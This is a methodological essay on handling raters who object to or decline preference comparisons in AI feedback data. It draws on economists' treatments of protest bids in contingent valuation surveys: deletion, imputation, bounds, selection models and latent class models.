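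The researchers tried three ways of moving people towards one rule or the other. Showing the relevant number beside each path worked for both rules, but to do this in practice, a developer would already need to know the scores that the raters are supposed to supply. Teaching people to calculate the number also worked for both rules, but the training carried over to a different game only for points collected. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired people out.

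Changing the question was the easiest method and had the smallest effect. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers significantly towards points collected, while "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect on how well regret predicted the answers. In a version of the game that involved chance, another wording significantly moved people towards a rule the researchers had not intended. These conditions had only nine or ten participants each, so the exact effects are uncertain, but the direction of the last result suggests that raters may not read a reworded question as intended.

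Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress that they want to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. That aim is easy to defend in a game where the experimenters set the points and nobody objects to the value of a coin. Their results can't show how such a change would affect raters' objections, because the task gave people nothing to object to and the researchers excluded answers of "can't tell".

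The same training could have several effects when the question is contested. Take a rater who thinks that the more informative reply to a grieving user is the wrong one to reward. If he had misunderstood "helpful", training clears up the confusion, and he never had an objection to remove. If the trainer gives him good reasons for the standard, he may come to accept it and drop his objection. Or he may still disagree but apply the standard because that is the job. He then correctly reports which reply is more informative, and his disagreement no longer affects his answers.

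In that last case the training has hidden the objection. Whether this matters depends on what the developer claims the data show. They are good evidence of which replies meet the developer's standard, but poor evidence of what people want an assistant to say to the bereaved. A choice between two replies does not show whether the rater objected, because it does not record the rater's reasons, as Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*.

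To find out which effect the training had, the developer could later show the trained raters some of the same pairs without the standard and ask which reply the assistant should give, with a button to refuse the question. A rater who has come to accept the standard should mostly answer as he did under it. If his choices return to what they were before training, he was only complying. An untrained comparison group would show how much answers drift without training. As with the debriefing question, the answers should not affect the raters' pay or quality scores.

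### Refusing to save effort

A refusal button helps raters who object to the question, but raters who want to finish quickly can use it too. In one of Sencar and colleagues' comparisons, the two replies averaged about 490 words together, which takes around two minutes to read. If a rater earns 40 cents per comparison, they would make about $12 an hour by reading everything and $144 an hour by refusing every pair after ten seconds.

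A few raters who refuse comparisons to save time can distort the count of objections. For example, if 100 raters are given 100 comparisons each, 95 of them might refuse three each because they object, which makes 285 refusals. The other five might refuse 60 each to save time, which makes 300. The developer would see a refusal rate of about 6 per cent and might conclude that objection is twice as common as it is.

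If developers make refusal harder to deter raters from refusing just to save time, it's fairer to add the same effort to every answer. Asking for explanations only of refusals wouldn't work anyway, because a rater can type "not appropriate" faster than he can read two replies. The developer could instead ask for a short reason after every answer, or wait a fixed time before showing the next comparison, whichever button the rater presses. The delay could be applied to a random half of the raters. If they refuse 3 per cent of comparisons and the others refuse 6 per cent, the difference is an estimate of the refusals made to save time. This estimate would miss raters who refuse because they want to save attention and don't mind waiting.

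Test questions and comparisons across topics can help catch raters who refuse questions to save effort, as they do with careless raters. But a rater who refuses only questions about abortion may still be doing so to save effort, because they take longer to read than questions about recipes.

Raters may also refuse because refusing looks responsible. Awad and colleagues raised this concern about the option "treat equally", and a rater who fears seeming callous may likewise prefer "No reply to this request should be given" to choosing between two replies. The developer could show half of the raters the same option worded as "This user should be left without an answer". If 12 per cent choose the first wording and 7 per cent the second, the developer should report both figures, because neither wording is neutral.

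## Dropping, keeping or filling in objectors' answers

Once an analyst has decided which answers are objections, they still have to decide how to handle them. Economists have mostly used three simple treatments: dropping the protest bids, keeping them as genuine bids of zero, or filling in amounts based on what similar people offered.

Keeping, dropping or filling in an objector's bid can change the mean a lot. Suppose that, of the five households that bid $0, $0, $10, $20 and $70, the eagle watcher wrote one of the zeros and her indifferent neighbour wrote the other. Keeping both zeros gives a mean of $20, and dropping the eagle watcher's raises it to $25. To fill in her bid, the analyst uses the bid of the household closest to hers in age, income and interest in birds. The mean becomes $34 if that household bid $70, or $22 if it bid $10.

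### What each treatment assumes

An analyst who drops protest bids and multiplies the mean of the rest by the population is still assigning a value to the objectors, because the total covers everybody. Leaving out the eagle watcher has the same effect as writing in $25 for her, the mean of the other four. Carson and Hanemann point out that dropping people who answer "don't know" to a yes-or-no question is likewise equivalent to splitting them between "yes" and "no" in the same proportions as everyone else. That would be a poor guess before a vote on a ballot measure, when most undecided people end up not voting in favour.

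In the simplest case, statisticians call answers "missing at random" if the missing ones follow the same pattern as the observed ones. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), a paper on making decisions with incomplete data, warns that although this assumption yields a single figure, "the cost in credibility may be high".

Filling in bids from similar people, called imputation, requires a weaker version of the assumption. Protesters may differ from the rest of the sample, as long as they would have bid the same as other people with the same recorded traits. The method fails if protesters differ from their matches in an unrecorded trait, such as how strongly they feel about eagles.

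Keeping the eagle watcher's zero is right for forecasting a vote on the tax, but not for estimating what eagles are worth to her. Carson and Hanemann report that economists once routinely dropped protest zeros but have gradually been abandoning the practice, because most protesters resemble people who say no or offer very little.

### Three treatments of the same wildlife bids

Halstead, Luloff and Stevens (1992), in *Protest Bidders in Contingent Valuation*, examined all three treatments using a survey from New England. In the spring of 1989, the survey team mailed questionnaires to 1,500 randomly chosen households. The team asked respondents to imagine that budget cuts had ended government wildlife programmes and that a private trust fund would take over. It then asked whether they would contribute a stated amount, between $5 and $150, every year for five years. Different households answered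 about bald eagles, wild turkeys, both birds together, coyote protection or coyote control.

Anyone who said no had to choose one of five statements. The table gives shortened versions of the statements for eagles, with approximate numbers calculated from the published percentages.

| Statement | People bidding zero | Treated as |
|---|---|---|
| The amount is too much, but I would give a smaller one (written in) | None | Positive bid |
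| Eagles should be preserved, but with taxes and licence fees instead of donations | 62 | Protest against the payment vehicle |
| Eagles are not worth anything to me | 21 | True zero |
| Preserving eagles is important to me, but I refuse to put a dollar value on it | 36 | Protest on ethical grounds |
| Other (please explain) | 87 | True zero |

The researchers had 305 bids to analyse. Of these, 207 were zero, and they coded 98 of the zeros as protests. They give the share of zero bidders who said the animals were worth nothing to them as 10 per cent in the results and 6 per cent in the conclusions. The 10 per cent figure fits the other counts, because the four groups then add up to almost exactly 207. Either way, few people said the wildlife had no value to them.

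The 87 people who ticked "Other", the largest group, are a bigger problem. If they had all been protesting too, dropping every protest would have left 120 people with an average bid of about $25, compared with $14.46 under the researchers' coding. So deciding who counts as a protester can matter more than deciding how to handle their answers.

To find out whether protesters were a distinct type of person, Halstead and colleagues used discriminant analysis, a statistical method for sorting people into known groups by their traits. They used seventeen characteristics, including age, income, education, hunting and past donations. The analysis correctly identified only 27 of the 98 protesters (28 per cent) and wrongly labelled 20 of the other 207 people as protesters. Its 91 mistakes were only slightly fewer than the 98 an analyst would make by assuming that nobody was protesting.

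This result undermines imputation. Protesters' recorded traits were much like everyone else's, so filling in their bids from people with similar traits would give them roughly the average bid, which is also the effect of dropping them. Halstead and colleagues therefore expect the two treatments to share the same bias. They add that recorded traits explain little of the variation in bids in surveys like this one.

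Yet the protesters gave less money to wildlife. In the previous year, 24 per cent of them had donated to wildlife management, compared with 38 per cent of the other respondents. Their average donation was $11.61, against $34.00. When asked how much of an unexpected $1,000 gift they would pass on to wildlife, they said $36 on average, compared with $76 for the others.

The protesters also differed from one another. Ethical protesters had actually given $27.58 on average and would give away $24 of the imaginary gift. People who objected to the payment vehicle had actually given only $5.23 but would give away $43. An analyst who filled in one typical value for all "protesters" would ignore this difference, and the two measures rank the groups' concern in opposite orders.

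### Why dropping protests lowered one of the means

People could write in an amount other than the one offered, so the researchers could analyse the answers both as open bids and as yes-or-no votes. They fitted two kinds of curve to the votes, one based on the price in dollars and the other on its logarithm.

| Estimate, per person per year | Protest zeros kept | Protest zeros dropped |
|---|---|---|
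| Average bid | $9.80 | $14.46 |
| Mean from the dollar curve | $7.93 | $11.66 |
| Median from the logarithmic curve | $7.00 | $9.00 |
| Mean from the logarithmic curve | $20.43 | $15.77 |

Three of the four estimates rise, as one would expect after removing 98 zeros. The mean from the logarithmic curve falls by 23 per cent. The reason lies in the shape of the curve, which without other variables is

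P(yes at price A) = 1 / (1 + (A/m)^b)

Here m is the median and b is how steeply support falls as the price rises. Protesters say no at every price, even $5. A curve fitted to many refusals at low prices and a few acceptances at high prices is rather flat and has a long tail, so it predicts that a few people will pay hundreds of dollars. Without the protesters, the curve starts higher and falls faster.

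If the mean covers every price, however high, a median of $7 and a b of 1.39 reproduce the mean of $20.43 with protesters included, and a median of $9 and a b of 1.82 reproduce the mean of $15.77 without them. On these figures, dropping the protesters raises predicted support at $5 from 61 to 74 per cent, leaves it at about 19 per cent at $20, and lowers it at $150 from 1.4 to 0.6 per cent. Prices above $150, which the survey never asked about, contribute about $5 to the first mean and $1 to the second, nearly the whole difference between them. The researchers' own model also included income, so these figures are approximate, but they suggest that the drop in the mean has very little to do with what protesters think of wildlife.

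### Why nobody can know the direction of the error in advance

Even with a simple average, dropping protesters can push the estimate either way. Let s be the share of protesters, R the mean bid of everyone else, and T what the good is worth on average to the protesters. The true mean is

(1 − s)R + sT

Dropping the protesters gives an estimate of R, which is too high by s(R − T) if R is greater than T, and too low by s(T − R) if T is greater. Keeping their zeros gives (1 − s)R, which is too low by sT.

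In New England, s was 0.32 and R was $14.46. If the wildlife was worth $5 to the average protester (T = $5), the true mean is $11.42, which is between the estimate with protests kept ($9.80) and the estimate with them dropped ($14.46). If T was $30, the true mean is $19.45 and both estimates are too low. Dropping protests gives a closer estimate than keeping them whenever T is more than half of R, or about $7.

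Nobody observes T, and it is easy to argue that it is high or low. Someone may refuse to price eagles because they matter more to him than money, or because he doesn't care much about them and finds a principled refusal more respectable than admitting it. Halstead and colleagues lean towards a low T because of the donations, and conclude that dropping their protesters probably overstates the mean.

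That conclusion depends on whom they compared the protesters with. In the text, they describe the comparison group as people who made positive bids, but in the published table they label it as all non-protesters, including those who thought the animals worthless. Positive bidders offered about $30 on average, roughly twice the $14.46 that an analyst assigns to protesters by dropping them. A typical protester could therefore value wildlife at less than a typical positive bidder does, but still at more than $14.46.

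Collins and Rosenberger (2007), in *Protest Adjustments in the Valuation of Watershed Restoration Using Payment Card Data*, tried to measure the error. They asked households in West Virginia what they would donate to clean up the Cheat River, which acidic mine water had polluted. Forty-four respondents supported the clean-up but refused to donate because they thought someone else should pay or doubted that the fund would raise enough. Collins and Rosenberger used a selection model, which estimates what people would have given while allowing for a link between that amount and the decision to protest. The model put the protesters' average at about $10, compared with $24 for donors, and the whole sample's average at $16.57.

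Counting the protesters as zeros gave $15, about 10 per cent below that figure, and assigning them the sample average gave $19, about 14 per cent above it. These error estimates are only as reliable as the model, and only 296 of the 2,000 invited households had answered. The study also illustrates the weakness of imputation. A separate model classed 87 per cent of the protesters, based on their recorded traits, as people who would pay. An analyst who matched them with similar donors could easily have filled in something near $24, more than twice the first model's estimate for them.

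Because the direction is unknown, Halstead and colleagues advise researchers to report a range. The low end treats protests as true zeros, and the high end gives protesters the sample mean or an imputed value. With average bids, the range would be $9.80 to $14.46. The true mean can't be below the low end if the programme makes nobody worse off, but it can be above the high end because protesters might value the good more than other people do, as in the example with a true mean of $19.45.

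They also think that dropping protests may do little harm when few people protest. The formula supports this, since the error is proportional to s. If 3 per cent of respondents protest and they value the good at $10 less than everyone else, dropping them raises the mean by 30 cents.

### One hundred raters

Suppose a hundred raters compare replies A and B on a form that lets them object to the question instead of choosing. Thirty-six prefer A, 24 prefer B and 40 object. If the developer drops the objectors, A wins with 36 of the remaining 60 votes, or 60 per cent.

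If the form had offered only A and B, the objectors would have had to choose one. If they had chosen at random, about 20 would have picked each reply, giving A 56 votes out of 100. Counting each objection as half a vote for each reply, as researchers sometimes do with ties, gives the same result.

To fill in the missing votes, the developer needs to know something about the raters. Suppose 30 younger raters answered, 24 of them for A, and 30 older raters answered, 12 of them for A. Of the 40 objectors, 35 are young and five are old. If the objectors would have voted like the raters their age who answered, 28 of the young ones and two of the old ones would have chosen A, giving A 66 of the 100 votes. If age made no difference to votes, or if objectors were equally common in both age groups, A would again get 60 per cent.

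| What the developer assumes about the 40 objectors | Share for A | Gap in scores (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|
| They would vote like everyone else (deletion) | 60% | 0.41 |
| They click at random | 56% | 0.24 |
| They would vote like others of their age (imputation) | 66% | 0.66 |
| They all prefer B | 36% | −0.58 |
| They all prefer A | 76% | 1.15 |

Keeping objectors' answers is riskier here than in a survey about money. A protest zero gives the analyst a low estimate, but a forced click between two texts gives no bound at all. If objectors click at random, they pull A's share towards one half and can change which reply is ahead only by chance. If they lean the same way, they can reverse the result. B wins if 27 or more of the 40 choose it, for example because it declines the request.

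Random clicks also make the difference harder to detect. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule of thumb for the number of votes needed for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. It is 2.63 divided by the square of the margin, which is the winner's share minus one half. If the winner's share is 60 per cent, that is 263 votes, which the developer could get from about 440 raters if 40 per cent of them object. Forcing the objectors to answer lowers the share to 56 per cent, which requires 731 raters, about two thirds more.

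Lee tested a similar choice, how to handle ties, on real votes from Chatbot Arena. Ties made up about 11 per cent of the votes for a typical pair of models and about 21 per cent for closely matched pairs. The 10th-percentile margin between models was 13.3 percentage points after dropping ties, 10.5 after splitting them evenly, and 9.3 after counting them all against one model. Detecting a margin of 9.3 points takes roughly twice as many votes as detecting one of 13.3.

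This shows that the treatment of people who decline to pick a winner can noticeably change results in feedback data, but not how large the effect would be for objections. Half a vote for each side fairly describes a tie, because the voter has judged the two replies equal, but an objector hasn't made that judgement. In data from a code-writing platform, Lee discarded "Both Bad" votes along with ties.

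### Reporting a range for ratings

A developer who would rather not guess can report what A's share would be if every objector preferred B and if every objector preferred A. For the hundred raters, these bounds are 36 and 76 per cent. The gap between them equals the share of answers that are missing, here 40 percentage points. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* traces bounds of this kind to work by the economist Charles Manski in 1989. According to *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026), narrowing such bounds requires further assumptions or information beyond the observed answers if the decision to answer may depend on the answer itself.

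The optional question about which reply is less bad could add information. Suppose 25 of the objectors answer it, 15 for A and 10 for B. A then has between 51 and 66 votes, so it leads whichever reply the other 15 objectors prefer. To count these answers as votes, the developer has to assume that "less bad" means the same as "better", which some objectors would dispute.

Bounds can also show which reply is ahead without a second question if objections are rare enough. A is certain to lead when more than half of all raters, including objectors, vote for it. If A has 60 per cent of the votes cast, its lead is certain as long as fewer than about 17 per cent of raters object. If it has 90 per cent, the limit is about 44 per cent.

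Few researchers report such ranges. *Bounding MrP* (2026), which uses bounds to estimate local public opinion from incomplete census data, suggests that political scientists may avoid them because they expect the ranges to be too wide to be useful. In its examples, on Swiss referendums and same-sex marriage in the United States, the ranges were narrow. A developer with many objectors will still get a wide range, because 40 missing answers out of 100 always leave a gap of 40 points. With only a hundred raters, adding the usual 95 per cent margins for sampling error widens the range to roughly 27 to 84 per cent.

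The bounds also assume that every objector prefers either A or B and has withheld that preference. If some have no preference, the bounds count votes that those people would never have cast sincerely.

Training a reward model requires a definite target for each comparison, so a developer can't train it on a range directly. One solution is to train it several times, treating the objectors differently each time, and check whether the resulting models rank new replies in the same order. The choice of treatment hardly matters for replies they rank the same way, and the developer can use any disagreements to identify which topics need better questions.

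### When one refusal removes the whole prompt

Dropping an objector's vote still leaves the votes of everyone else who judged the same pair, but some developers discard much more. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues discarded the whole sample if even one rater answered "Neither response is valid", which removed the prompt, both replies and the answers of the other two to four raters.

Suppose each rater refuses 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.95³, or 86 per cent, with three raters and 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent, with five, so the rule would remove between 14 and 23 per cent of samples. With five raters, a hundred samples contain 500 answers, about 25 of them refusals, and the developer would discard about 113 answers to remove those 25. Samples with more raters would also be more likely to be removed.

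Refusals are probably not independent, since raters tend to have trouble with the same prompts. If all the refusals fell on the same 5 per cent of samples, the rule would remove only those. Clustering like this reduces the number of samples lost but concentrates the losses on particular subjects. For example, if a tenth of the prompts are contentious and draw refusals from 32 per cent of raters, while the rest draw them from 2 per cent, the average is still 5 per cent. With three raters, the rule removes 69 per cent of the contentious samples and 6 per cent of the others, and contentious prompts shrink from 10 per cent of the data to under 4 per cent. With five raters, they shrink to under 2 per cent.

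These refusal rates are invented, and the option in HelpSteer3-Preference captures only some objections. The guidelines reserve it for "egregious issues" with the quality of the replies. Raters could use it only after giving both replies 1 or 2 out of 5 for helpfulness, and they had to begin their explanation by saying that the two were equally unhelpful. Someone who thinks neither reply should exist might well rate both that low. But a rater who finds one reply very helpful but objects to helpfulness as the standard, or to how the ratings will be used, has no suitable option.

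Many prompts that might provoke objections never reached the rating stage, because raters first flagged tasks that nobody should rate. These included requests for unsafe content and for medical, legal or financial advice, whatever the user's intentions. Raters would probably have flagged a request for a message to frighten a former partner. For prompts with a false premise, the guidelines told raters to generally prefer a reply that points out the mistake. If one of the replies did so, a rater could express the objection by choosing it.

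Answers from raters who objected but chose a reply anyway went through another filter. After removing the refused samples, Wang and colleagues kept only the three answers that agreed most closely, on a scale from −3 (the first reply is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). If five raters give 2, 2, 1, −3 and −3, for example, the first three answers stay and their average rounds to 2, so the data show a clear win for the second reply. The filter discards the answers of the two raters who strongly preferred the first reply, whether they were objecting, being careless or expressing a sincere minority view. Wang and colleagues dropped the whole sample if even the three closest answers differed by more than two points.

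The remaining answers agree very well, with a weighted kappa of 0.89. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to removing outliers and disputed samples. High agreement in data filtered this way can't show that the raters accepted the question.

*Omni-Reward* (2025), a project on reward models for text, images and other media, also removed whole items, 38 per cent of its samples in all. It removed 23 per cent because the criterion for judging the outputs was too vague or too specific, and 15 per cent because raters could not agree on a winner. A disputed criterion could end up in either group. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, instead dropped individual judgments. It excluded 151 of 972 for incomplete answers, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour, and kept 821 from 87 participants.

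Losing raters does a different kind of damage from losing prompts. If a developer drops the objectors' answers about abortion but keeps everyone else's, the reward model still learns which replies about abortion the remaining raters prefer. The risk is selection bias, because those raters may want different things from the assistant than the objectors do. A developer who knows who dropped out can sometimes reduce the bias by giving more weight to similar people who stayed, as with the younger raters above.

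If a filter removes the prompts about abortion, reweighting can't help, because no answers on the subject are left. The reward model will still score replies about abortion when users ask, but it has to extrapolate from comparisons about recipes, code and holiday plans. A test set filtered the same way won't reveal the problem, since it contains hardly any such prompts. The developer could therefore get good test results from a model that has learned least about the most contested subjects.

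Discarded items may still be useful. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of reward models, found that relabelling discarded data and putting it back improved performance. The paper could not explain the improvement and suggests studying why filtering removes particular examples. Its raters followed detailed guidelines instead of stating their own preferences, so the result may not carry over to prompts that people object to.

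A developer can avoid most of these losses by keeping the prompt and the ordinary answers and recording how many raters refused. Anyone who disagrees with how the developer treated the refusals can then treat them differently, which is impossible once the developer has deleted the sample.

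## Models that separate objections from preferences

Analysts who drop objectors' answers, keep them or fill in new ones all assume something about what the objectors would have preferred. Economists have developed models that estimate the decision to object and the preference together. These models use the data to estimate how far objectors differ from everyone else, but they need assumptions too.

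### One equation for objecting and one for the value

A sample selection model has two equations. In the eagle survey they might be

willingness to answer = a + b × trust in the fund + u

value of the eagles = c + d × income + e

A respondent answers the question about money if the first quantity is above zero, and objects if it is below. The analyst learns the value only for people who answer. The error terms, u and e, stand for everything about a person that the survey did not record, and the model estimates their correlation, ρ (rho). If ρ is positive, people who are unusually ready to answer also tend to value eagles unusually highly, so objectors tend to value them less than others with the same recorded traits. If ρ is negative, objectors tend to value eagles more, like the eagle watcher.

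Suppose that 80 per cent of people answer, that the true mean value is $20, and that unrecorded differences in value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10. If ρ is 0.5, the people who answer have a mean of $21.75 and the objectors have a mean of $13. If ρ is −0.5, the means are $18.25 and $27. Deleting the objectors therefore makes the estimate $1.75 too high when ρ is 0.5 and $1.75 too low when ρ is −0.5.

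If ρ is zero, the analyst can delete the protests and still get an unbiased estimate of how income affects value. The analyst must then average the equation's predictions over everyone's income, including the objectors', because objectors may be poorer than the rest. Deleting protests and simply averaging the remaining bids is safe only under stricter conditions. According to Collins and Rosenberger, protesting must be unrelated to the format of the question, the pattern of true zeros, the traits that explain value, and the value itself.

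Nobody observes the objectors' values, so the model has to estimate ρ by comparing groups with different chances of answering. Suppose trust in the fund makes people more likely to answer but doesn't affect how much they value eagles. If people with little trust who answer bid more than trusting people do, the difference must come from selection, because only those who valued eagles unusually highly answered despite their distrust.

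Without a variable that affects whether people object but not what they prefer, the model can separate the two only by relying on the assumed shape of the bell curve, which the analyst cannot check. Income can't be that variable because it may affect both. If richer people bid more, the cause could be their income or a difference in who chose to answer.

The safest variable is one the researcher assigns at random. For example, a developer could show a random half of the raters a reminder that they may decline any comparison without losing pay. Suppose 90 per cent answer without the reminder, and 60 per cent of them choose reply A. With the reminder, only 70 per cent answer, and 64 per cent of them choose A. Out of every hundred raters, A therefore gets 54 votes without the reminder and about 45 with it. The 20 raters who answer only without the reminder account for the difference of about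 nine votes, so about 46 per cent of them choose A, compared with 64 per cent of those who answer even when reminded.

That is evidence that objections and preferences are related, provided the reminder does not change which reply people prefer. Ten in every hundred raters refuse in both versions, so a selection model has to extrapolate their preferences. If they split like the 20 who refuse only after the reminder, A's share among all raters is about 59 per cent, not the 64 per cent a developer would get by deleting everyone who declined after the reminder. The method needs a lot of data, since even with 1,000 raters in each half, the margin of error on the 46 per cent is about 19 percentage points.

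### Two surveys that used the correction

*A general model for treatment of protests and no-answer responses* (Wu, Chen and Liou, 2017) applies a selection model to a survey about protecting the Changhua coastal wetland in Taiwan. Of the 405 respondents, 97 protested and 69 gave no answer. The first stage used six traits, including education and income, to estimate each person's chance of protesting or not answering. The second stage estimated willingness to pay, with two extra terms to correct for selection.

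When respondents directly stated the most they would pay, the model's estimated mean was 957 Taiwan dollars per household per year. Dropping the protests and missing answers gave 988, only 3 per cent more. Counting protests as zeros gave 461.

Wu and colleagues nevertheless report that deletion understates the total benefit by 39 per cent. They get this figure because they multiplied the 988 by only 59 per cent of Taiwan's households, which treats the households that the deleted respondents represent as paying nothing. Multiplying by all 8.2 million households gives a total 3 per cent above the model's.

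The correction itself may also be unreliable, because all six traits in the first stage appear again in the second, leaving no variable that affects only protesting. In the corrected equation, membership of an environmental organisation lowers willingness to pay by 1,563 dollars, which is more than the average person would pay. In the version that counted protests as zeros, membership raised it by 216 dollars, though not significantly. The model probably can't separate the effects of the traits from the effects of selection, so there is little reason to prefer 957 to 988.

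In the Cheat River survey, Collins and Rosenberger estimated ρ at 0.86, which means that people with a higher value for the clean-up were much less likely to protest. Several variables appeared only in the protest equation, including education and whether the respondent cared about the river only for their own use. But the researchers chose the variables by dropping weak predictors rather than by arguing that those left only in the protest equation had no effect on value. Someone who cares only about using the river might easily value its restoration differently from other respondents.

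The correction also lowered the estimated mean for donors from $97.61 to $24.39, which Collins and Rosenberger interpret as a sign that donors had exaggerated what they would give. However, the model assumes that each donor's true value lies in the range they ticked, and two thirds of them ticked $50 or more. Even if every donor's true value were the lowest amount in their published range, the mean would be about $94. Applying the published coefficients to each group's average traits gives roughly $95 for donors and $13 for protesters. The low value for protesters therefore looks sound within the model, but the $24 for donors is probably a calculation error.

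The mistake would change the estimated error from each simple treatment. With donors at $97.61 and protesters at $10.09, the mean for the whole sample is about $63. Counting protesters as zeros gives $61, 3 per cent too low, and dropping them gives $74, 17 per cent too high. The published errors were 10 and 14 per cent respectively.

### Protest as a matter of degree

Selection models divide people into those who protest and those who don't. Latent class models instead estimate each person's probability of belonging to each of several hidden groups. Frey and Pirscher used them to describe types of protester. *Protesting or Justifying?* (Cunha-e-Sá, Madureira and colleagues, 2010) estimated the groups and their willingness to pay at the same time.

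Their survey asked 706 visitors to the Douro wine region in Portugal whether they would pay between €10 and €100 a year in extra tax to preserve its traditional landscape. All respondents, including the 32 per cent who said yes, then rated their agreement with a list of statements. Five of these measured protest, such as "It is not fair to ask me to pay". With two classes, the probability of a person's answers is

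P(class 1) × P(yes or no, given class 1) × P(ratings, given class 1 and the yes or no)

plus the same product for class 2. The computer looks for the classes that make the observed answers most probable.

The model put 24 per cent of people in a class with strong protest attitudes. Suppose someone refuses to pay €100 and strongly agrees that they already pay enough taxes for the landscape. According to the published estimates, 78 per cent of the strong protest class and 9 per cent of the other class would answer this way. Allowing for class sizes, this person has about a 72 per cent chance of belonging to the strong protest class. The analyst can use that probability without labelling the person a protester.

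Strong protesters would often still pay. Their median willingness to pay was €8.00, against €13.40 in the other class. The fitted curves imply that 44 per cent of strong protesters would pay €10, compared with 54 per cent of the others. At €100, the figures are 7 and 25 per cent.

Cunha-e-Sá and colleagues also allowed for the possibility that people who refuse to pay later exaggerate their objections to justify refusing. In the class with weaker protest attitudes, 74 per cent of those who refused agreed that it was unfair to ask them to pay, compared with 38 per cent of those who accepted. When the researchers left justification out of the model, the gap between the two medians grew from €5.40 to €11.40.

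The pattern could also arise without justification if people within one class differ in how strongly they object. Those who object more may refuse for that reason, and they would also agree more with the protest statements without exaggerating. A model with only two classes can't easily distinguish this from justification, so the smaller gap is not necessarily the more accurate one.

In *Protester or non-protester*, Meyerhoff, Bartczak and Liebe (2012) analysed the protest beliefs of all respondents in two contingent valuation surveys and found evidence that protest varies by degree. Both surveys had a latent class with strong protest beliefs, but neither had a class free of them, which would have shown what people bid when they have no objection. They conclude that latent class models are useful for describing who protests and how strongly, but may not be the best way to get unbiased estimates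 of willingness to pay.

A developer who sorted raters into classes could have the same difficulty. The class with the weakest objections would be convenient to train on, but its members might still object on some topics. They might also want different things from the assistant for reasons unrelated to objecting.

### Correcting for a changed scenario

Some people answer a version of the scenario that they find more believable, instead of accepting or rejecting the one they were given. Cameron and colleagues tried to estimate what these people would have chosen if they had accepted the scenario as written, in a survey about blood tests that reduce the risk of illness.

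After each choice, the survey asked respondents when they thought they would begin to value each programme's benefits highly. They could tick a range of years or "never". Suppose the scenario puts the start of an illness 20 years away, but a man ticks six to ten years. His mismatch is −10, which is the nearest end of his range (10) minus the stated time (20). If his range included 20 years, his mismatch would be zero.

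The researchers then let these answers change the weight that people gave to each feature of a programme:

weight = basic weight + shift if "never" + shift per year × mismatch

After estimating the shifts, they set "never" and the mismatch to zero for everyone and recalculated willingness to pay. In effect, they predicted how the sample would have answered if everyone had believed the survey's dates.

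The correction had large effects. Most estimates rose for illnesses that start immediately. For example, a 60-year-old's willingness to pay to reduce the risk of a long fatal illness by one in a million rose from under $1 to $6.93. Most estimates fell for illnesses that start 20 years later.

The method assumes that people who doubted the dates would otherwise have had the same preferences as people who accepted them. That might not be true of someone who ticked "never" because they have little interest in preventive medicine. Cameron and colleagues acknowledge that stated beliefs and willingness to pay may have common causes, since both come from the same person.

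A developer could adapt the correction for raters who don't believe a user's claim to be a nurse. After each comparison, the developer would ask raters whether they believed the claim, and would include a shift for disbelief in the reward model. With that shift set to zero, the model would predict which reply the raters would choose for a real nurse. Cameron and colleagues argue that correction makes more sense for estimating what fully informed people want than for predicting the choices of people who have the same doubts. If many users who claim to be nurses are not nurses, the raters' doubts contain information that the developer should keep.

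### What people mean by a coin flip

Models of this kind also exist for choices between two options. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people in the United States which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependent children. In the first of two studies, everyone answered the same 15 questions, but 62 people could choose to flip a coin, while another 60 had to pick a patient.

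On every question, both groups gave more votes to the same patient, the majority patient. The forced group cast 751 votes for majority patients and 149 for minority patients. The group with the coin cast 581 votes for majority patients and 74 for minority patients, and flipped the coin 275 times.

| How the votes are counted | Votes for majority patients | Total votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 751 | 900 | 83.4% |
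| Coin flips deleted | 581 | 655 | 88.7% |
| Coin flips split evenly | 718.5 | 930 | 77.3% |

Neither treatment of the coin flips reproduces the result of forcing a choice. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both at the 1 per cent level, but their test appears to treat each person's 15 votes as independent, which overstates the evidence.

Majority patients got 62.5 per cent of the responses in the group with the coin, where another 29.6 per cent were coin flips, and 83.4 per cent in the group without it. If the two groups had similar views, about 71 per cent of the flips would probably have gone to the majority patient had the raters been forced to choose. Deleting the flips is equivalent to assuming 89 per cent, and splitting them evenly is equivalent to assuming 50. This suggests that people who flipped the coin leaned the same way as everyone else, but less strongly.

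For their second study, the researchers wrote down several possible reasons for indecision as formulas. Each patient has a value, u, which is a weighted sum of the three traits. Each response gets a score, and the probability of a response is

exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over the three responses

The threshold λ determines how readily a person flips the coin. Under the small-difference model, for example, the score for patient A is u(A) − u(B) and the score for the coin is λ. If λ is 1, the chance of a coin flip is 55 per cent when A is better by 0.5 and 12 per cent when A is better by 3.

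The table gives the number of people whose held-out answers each model predicted best. The last three rows list comparison models.

| Model | Score for patient A | Score for the coin | Best fit, coin allowed | Best fit, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference | u(A) − u(B) | λ | 29 | 26 |
| Large difference | u(A) − u(B) | Twice the size of the difference, minus λ | 11 | 31 |
| Both options poor | u(A) | λ | 8 | 1 |
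| Both options good | u(A) | Twice the lower of the two values, minus λ | 22 | 1 |
| Conflict: neither is better on every trait | A's smallest advantage on any trait | λ | 0 | 2 |
| Standard choice model | – | – | 5 | 4 |
| Random answers | – | – | 1 | 6 |
| Neural network | – | – | 30 | 61 |

Each person judged 40 randomly generated pairs, 20 for fitting the models and 20 for testing them. Each group had 132 people, but the researchers left out 26 in the coin group who never flipped the coin. The researchers included the large-difference model for completeness and were surprised that it fitted anyone.

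No single reason fits everybody, but the data can barely distinguish between the reasons. In the coin group, the small-difference model typically gave a probability of 43 per cent to the answer a person actually chose, the both-good model 44 per cent and the standard model 41 per cent. Guessing would give 33 per cent. With 20 answers per person, the model that fits someone best could easily do so by luck.

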